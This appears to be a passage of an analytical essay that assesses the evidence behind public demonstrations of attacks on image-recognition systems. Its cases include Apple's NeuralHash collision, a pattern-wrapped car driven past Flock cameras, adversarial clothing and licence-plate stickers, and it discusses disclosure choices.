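How much a public demonstration proves depends on who ran it, how many trials they reported, whether they included a control, and what they claim it shows. The organiser usually chooses the conditions and can leave out failed attempts, whereas an auditor should fix the conditions in advance and report every failure. A single pair of pictures is enough to prove that a hash function has collisions, because anyone can recompute the two hashes, but driving past a camera once proves much less, because cameras sometimes miss ordinary cars too.

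### A collision in Apple's NeuralHash

On 5 August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs for known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. The phone would compute a hash of each picture, called a NeuralHash, and compare it with a list that users could not read. On 18 August, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar announced that the hash function was already present in iOS 14.3, an earlier version of the iPhone's software, and published a working copy. Another person soon used the copy to produce a collision, meaning two different images with the same hash, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version*. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* credits the collision to Cory Cornelius.

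Apple told the news site Motherboard that people had analysed a generic version of NeuralHash, not the final one. It said that once an account reached 30 matches, a second, secret hash function on Apple's servers would check the pictures, and then a person would look at them.

The first part of this reply was weak. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University and a critic of the plan, said that if this version had collisions, he expected the final one to have them too, unless Apple changed the function. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's 2026 tests suggest he was right, because a newer NeuralHash did about as badly as the old one.

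The second check was a better answer, and Apple had already described it the week before. To frame an innocent person, an attacker would have needed hashes from the secret list and more than 30 matching pictures, and would then have had to fool the second function and a human reviewer. Nicholas Weaver, another researcher, told Motherboard that attackers could do little more than "annoy Apple's response team with garbage images".

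Educated Guesswork agreed that the collision did not materially change the situation, but pointed out limits in each protection. Some listed hashes would probably leak. The second hash function would help only if pictures that fooled the first were unlikely to fool the second, and Apple had published no figures on this. Reviewers could prevent false reports to the police unless they had too many pictures to check.

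The collision was also not directly relevant to evasion, where someone alters a listed picture so that it no longer matches. According to the article, the only clear countermeasure to evasion was keeping the function secret, which would have conflicted with Apple's promise that outside researchers could verify it.

In *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2021) called the plan "a bad idea from the start" and argued that Apple had considered the cryptography but not how people might attack the whole system. His criticism fits evasion better than false accusations, which Apple had thought about, as its layers of checks show.

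### Why Apple dropped the plan

Apple postponed the plan on 3 September 2021, 16 days after the collision, and said in December 2022 that it had abandoned it. The timing does not show that the collision caused the postponement, because critics had been attacking the plan on privacy grounds since the day Apple announced it. Their main objection was that a government could demand that Apple search phones for other material, such as political pictures. On 19 August, more than 90 civil-society groups published a letter asking Apple to drop the plan, which they are unlikely to have organised in response to a collision from the previous day.

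Apple's own explanations also suggest that its reason was privacy. In 2021 it cited feedback from customers, advocacy groups and researchers. In 2022 it said that companies could protect children without combing through personal data, and in 2023 it warned that scanning private files could lead to demands for wider surveillance. These may not have been its real reasons, and the feedback from researchers presumably included the collision. But even a perfect hash function would not have answered the main objection, because a government could still misuse an accurate scanner.

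The collision probably added to the pressure on Apple by providing a concrete example of a technical warning. It did not show that the system would have accused innocent people, and nobody can tell whether Apple would have gone ahead with the system if the collision had not occurred.

### The wrapped Toyota

The best-known demonstration of 2026 was much harder to check. Bill Swearingen, a security professional in Kansas City, began a project called noRecognition after worrying that cameras might track him at a protest. He wanted to print patterns on clothing that would keep software from noticing or identifying the wearer. According to Wilmore's *No Recognition* (2026), most of the work was still in simulation in June. The simulation software added a pattern to pictures of people in plain clothes and compared the results with the originals.

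Swearingen presented a test on a car at the hacker conference Def Con in Las Vegas on 7 August. He and Donut Media, which makes car videos for YouTube, had covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of his patterns and driven it past a Flock camera. According to Cluley's *An "invisible" car?* (2026), the camera recorded the car but its software logged nothing. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen told TechCrunch, although he said the wheels had been a problem.

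TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports that the researcher had run about 31 million tests, and that his software had produced patterns that could defeat all 11 open-source detection programs he tried. The tests were digital, and many were steps in an automated search for better patterns. Their number shows how hard the software searched, but it is almost no evidence of how often a finished pattern works in front of a camera. In August, the public evidence on that question came from one car.

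In Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), Swearingen said that he could defeat any single model but was still looking for "that one pattern that works across many models at once". Beating all 11 programs therefore does not mean that one pattern beat them all. A single pattern is harder to find but would be more useful, because a person walking through a city passes cameras from several makers.

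The project's simulations included a better control than most demonstrations. According to the hobby blog hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), the researchers compared each pattern with a solid black garment covering the same area, to subtract the effect of hiding part of the body. A detector taken from a commercial camera missed the wearer in 148 of 240 simulated tests, or 61.7 per cent. The blog does not give the black garment's miss rate in those tests, so how much of the effect came from the pattern is unknown. The figures are also for clothing worn by people, so they do not show how well patterned vinyl would work on a car.

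Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* (2026) called the demonstration encouraging but "still a single test", and noted that Donut Media had not yet released its video. The video came out around the start of September and made the result look weaker.

| Condition of the Yaris | What the camera did |
|---|---|
| No wrap | Detected the car, with more than 90% confidence |
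| Pattern on the body | Still detected the car |
| Pattern on the body and over the windows | Did not trigger |

Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), which describes the video, reports that the pattern on the body sometimes seemed to have no effect. The article gives no number of passes for any of the three conditions. It calls the result a "wildly impractical proof of concept" because the covered windows blocked the driver's view and the car was easy to spot.

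The unwrapped car was a useful control because it showed that the camera was working, but the demonstration lacked a car with its body and windows covered in plain vinyl. A car without visible windows is unusual input for any detector, so some of the effect may have come from the covering rather than the pattern. The project's simulations controlled for this with the black garment.

Neither test was independent, because Donut Media worked with Swearingen on both. That is no reason to think anyone faked the result, but a test by a group with no product to sell or video to make would be stronger evidence. No such test seems to have appeared.

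Flock does not reply to the claim in Cluley's article or in either of the Carscoops reports. That August, the company shortened its recommended data storage period and began cutting off officers who appear to misuse the system, according to *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026). These changes address misuse by the police, and the article does not mention adversarial patterns. It describes a much larger protest movement. At least 100 cities had switched off cameras like Flock's or cancelled contracts, and vandals had attacked Flock cameras in at least 36 states. One man in Minnesota blocks a camera's view a few times a week with a sign on a roof rake, which works whatever software Flock uses.

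### Clothes sold as camouflage

The demonstration used a car, but the crowdfunding campaign that Swearingen launched the same week sold mostly clothes. He asked for $5,000. By 4 September, 1,138 people had pledged $194,103, according to *The Camouflage Hoodie* by the blogger rawveg (2026).

The day before the Def Con demonstration, Schneier (2026) warned in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* against clothing of this kind in general, which he worried was "mostly security theater" that people might "mistakenly rely on". He argued that nobody has reason to trust it without serious testing, and that even a garment that passes a test may stop working when the camera company updates its software.

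To counter updates, Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that camera companies cannot train their software on them, and he generates a different pattern for each buyer. This may delay a response, but the cameras still record everyone who wears the clothes, so a company could collect its own examples. It may not need them, because Li and colleagues' training method made a detector much more resistant to clothing patterns it had never seen. Individual patterns also make Schneier's first objection harder to answer, because a test of one customer's shirt gives little evidence about another's.

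Artists and designers have made such clothing for more than a decade. Adam Harvey developed CV Dazzle, a style of camouflage against face detection, and then Stealth Wear, which uses heat-reflecting fabric to hide the wearer from overhead thermal cameras. His later HyperFace project instead aimed to overload the software with false faces, as he explains in ITPro's *Artist creates anti-surveillance clothing*. At Def Con, security researcher Kate Rose presented clothes covered with pictures of licence plates. *This Shirt Hates Surveillance* describes their purpose as filling plate databases with noise. In the terms used for road signs, HyperFace and Rose's clothes are appearing attacks, while most of the others are hiding attacks.

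Where designers and researchers give figures for such clothes, the numbers look comparable but measure different things.

| Garment | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirt from Northeastern University and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab | 57% | Video frames in which a detector missed the wearer |
| Knitwear from the Italian company Cap_able | About 60% | The designer's own success rate against YOLO |
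| Cap_able T-shirt, 2025 | Up to 75% | YOLO's confidence that it sees an orange |
| noRecognition clothing | 61.7% | Simulated tests in which a detector missed the wearer |

The 57 per cent figure for the T-shirt comes from Quartz's *Anti-surveillance t-shirts don't fool security cameras*. A person walking past a camera appears in many frames, so a detector that misses 57 per cent of them will usually still find the wearer. The 60 per cent figure comes from The Record's *Facial recognition's latest foe*, in which Cap_able's founder, Rachele Didero, describes success as the software identifying, for example, a giraffe instead of a human face. The 75 per cent reported in Cone Magazine's *Opacity Is a Right* is not a success rate, because YOLO can be confident that a shirt contains an orange and also detect the person wearing it.

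Another problem with the claims about faces is that YOLO in its usual form detects people and objects, while face recognition is done by a separate system. A shirt that hides a body from an object detector may still leave the face visible to a face-recognition system. Swearingen discussed this distinction in Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*, but a buyer who sees only a headline about "AI cameras" could easily miss it.

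Opponents of surveillance, who would benefit if the clothes worked, have given similar warnings. The campaign group DeFlock The USA responded to a viral video of shirts printed with plate-like patterns in *Can a Shirt Really Confuse a Flock Camera?* (2026). The group says that the video's description provides no data on how consistently the shirts work, and that a plate reader may also check for a vehicle's shape and speed, which a pedestrian cannot imitate. It calls the shirts "clever commentary" and recommends requesting public records and speaking at council meetings.

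A shirt designed to fool image classifiers can succeed as commentary even if it doesn't hide the wearer, because people notice it and talk about cameras. But it is dangerous for someone who wears it to a protest believing that it works, and who would otherwise have stayed at home or covered their face.

### Licence-plate stickers and the law

The YouTuber Benn Jordan has demonstrated a clear sticker for licence plates that leaves the characters readable to people but disrupts plate-reading software. A local campaign against Flock promotes the work under the title *The Sticker That Blinds Flock's AI* (DeFlockILM, 2026). Carscoops' description includes no success rate or number of trials. Both figures would be useful, because Kalidasu and Ganapathy's printed border helped the plate reader in some night photographs.

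Flock's public criticism of Jordan concerns a different video, so neither the criticism nor the response to it is evidence about the sticker. That video, which he and others published in November 2025, is about breaking into the company's cameras, a matter of computer security rather than adversarial inputs. In a blog post, Flock said that a claim to have "hacked 80,000 Flock cameras" showed how little credibility the people in the video had. In *Trust Me, Bro*, the critics' site Have I Been Flocked disputes the quotation and gives the video's actual title as "We Hacked Flock Safety Cameras in under 30 Seconds".

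Cluley writes that the noRecognition wrap covers the car's body but not its plate because obscuring a plate is illegal. The rules vary by state. Section 320.061 of the Florida Statutes forbids attaching material on or around a plate if it interferes with the ability to read or record the plate's details. A sticker that prevents cameras, but not people, from reading the plate could therefore be illegal in Florida. So could a border entirely outside the plate, which Kalidasu and Ganapathy believe is legal in Texas.

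On 1 October 2025, Florida made such violations a crime that can lead to jail. Legislators had passed the change that spring, the statute already banned interfering with recording, and the new law also covers mechanical devices that flip or hide plates, so it was not simply a response to Jordan's videos. People continue to build these devices. Charles (2026) writes in *YouTuber Invents Device That Makes License Plates Disappear When Passing Flock Cameras* that one of them raises serious legal questions. Such devices hide the plate from everyone, so they don't test whether a classifier can be fooled by a plate in plain view.

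License plate laws do not settle whether a patterned car body or shirt is legal. Cluley leaves open whether a legislature might one day ban car wraps designed to fool surveillance software.

### How news reports retell the research

Eykholt and colleagues' stop-sign experiment used classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves and pictures that they had cropped by hand. It involved no self-driving car. Many people know the experiment only from news stories, however, and The Record's article on knitwear says that Dawn Song, one of the researchers, found a way to make a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for something else by fooling "the car's image classifier".

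Tangermann's article on the person-hiding patch, *This Colorful Picture is Like an Invisibility Cloak for AI*, says that the patch makes the wearer invisible to automatic surveillance cameras. Thys and colleagues had published a success rate only for digital patches, not for the printed card. One article cannot show how often journalists overstated such results.

Press coverage can also exaggerate an attack's failure. The Quartz headline says that anti-surveillance T-shirts "don't fool security cameras", while the article reports a 57 per cent success rate in video of a real wearer. In November 2026, Edwards (2026), in *Artist creates camouflage shirt that's specially designed to fool AI surveillance cameras*, covered a shirt by the Berlin artist Simon Weckert that targets YOLO. The article is more careful than its headline, and its subtitle concedes that the shirt is "no invisibility cloak".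 In September, Koebler (2026), in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, had reported seeing the shirt work. A reporter's eyewitness account is stronger evidence than the artist's word, but it is not a measured success rate.

Researchers share the blame for overselling these attacks. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020), a review of research on physical attacks, found that real-world testing was minimal and often done as "an afterthought or as a demonstration". Papers gave few details about the people who took part. Several of the reviewers had heard from activists who wanted to use such techniques in dangerous situations, so overselling them could put people at risk. Biometric Update's *Biometrics researchers play too fast and loose with flashy findings* adds that research organisations rarely ask for corrections to articles that flatter them.

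According to VentureBeat's *Study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks on surveillance AI* (2020), the reviewers recommended testing in varied surroundings and on people of different heights, weights and body shapes, including people who use mobility aids. They also wanted journals and conferences to require a clear statement of each trial's limits. Journalists could similarly state in one sentence what the researchers tested and how many times.

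### What to publish and what to withhold

People who find a weakness have to decide how much to reveal, and each choice leaves somebody unable to check or fix something.

| Choice | Example | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the maker first | PhotoDNA attacks, 2026 | The maker can prepare a response | The public learns later |
| Withhold product names | Tests of four production cars | Attackers do not learn which model to target | Owners do not learn either |
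| Withhold the software | Licence-plate border | Copying the attack takes more work | Others find it harder to repeat the test |
| Withhold the best patterns | noRecognition | Camera companies cannot train on them | Buyers must trust the seller |
| Publish working software | NeuralHash, 2021 | Outsiders can check the claim at once | Anyone can use it |

The case for publishing working software was unusually strong for NeuralHash because Apple had said that researchers could verify the function and had not yet started scanning. People could therefore examine the plan before anyone depended on it. But the copy of NeuralHash that let researchers demonstrate a collision could also have helped offenders prepare to evade the scanner.

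Publishing a working evasion tool is riskier once a platform uses the matching program to find child abuse images, because an offender can use the tool immediately, whereas the platform may need months to replace the hash function and recompute its list. The public needs to know that the program can fail, how often it fails under stated conditions, and whether its maker has responded, but researchers can report all of this without releasing a working tool. They could give the full evidence to the maker and to an independent reviewer who can confirm it.

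On surveillance clothing, Swearingen argues that people with something to hide "can already wear masks". A report by the research organisation RAND supports part of this argument. It found that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US military uses than academic papers imply, and that simpler methods are often cheaper and more effective. The argument is reasonable for the wrapped Yaris, which any witness would remember. It is weaker for the scarf Swearingen told Wilmore he wants to make, because the scarf would not attract attention as a mask does. He wants it to be so ordinary that someone sitting beside the wearer would have no idea of its purpose.

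Sellers who keep their patterns secret protect their products from camera companies, but they also prevent buyers from finding out whether the products work. A seller could lend clothes to an independent laboratory that agrees not to publish the patterns. The laboratory could test the clothes on several people and cameras, with plain clothes for comparison, and publish all results, including failures. It could repeat the test after major software updates. Buyers would then know the risk they were taking, and neither camera companies nor criminals would get a pattern to copy.
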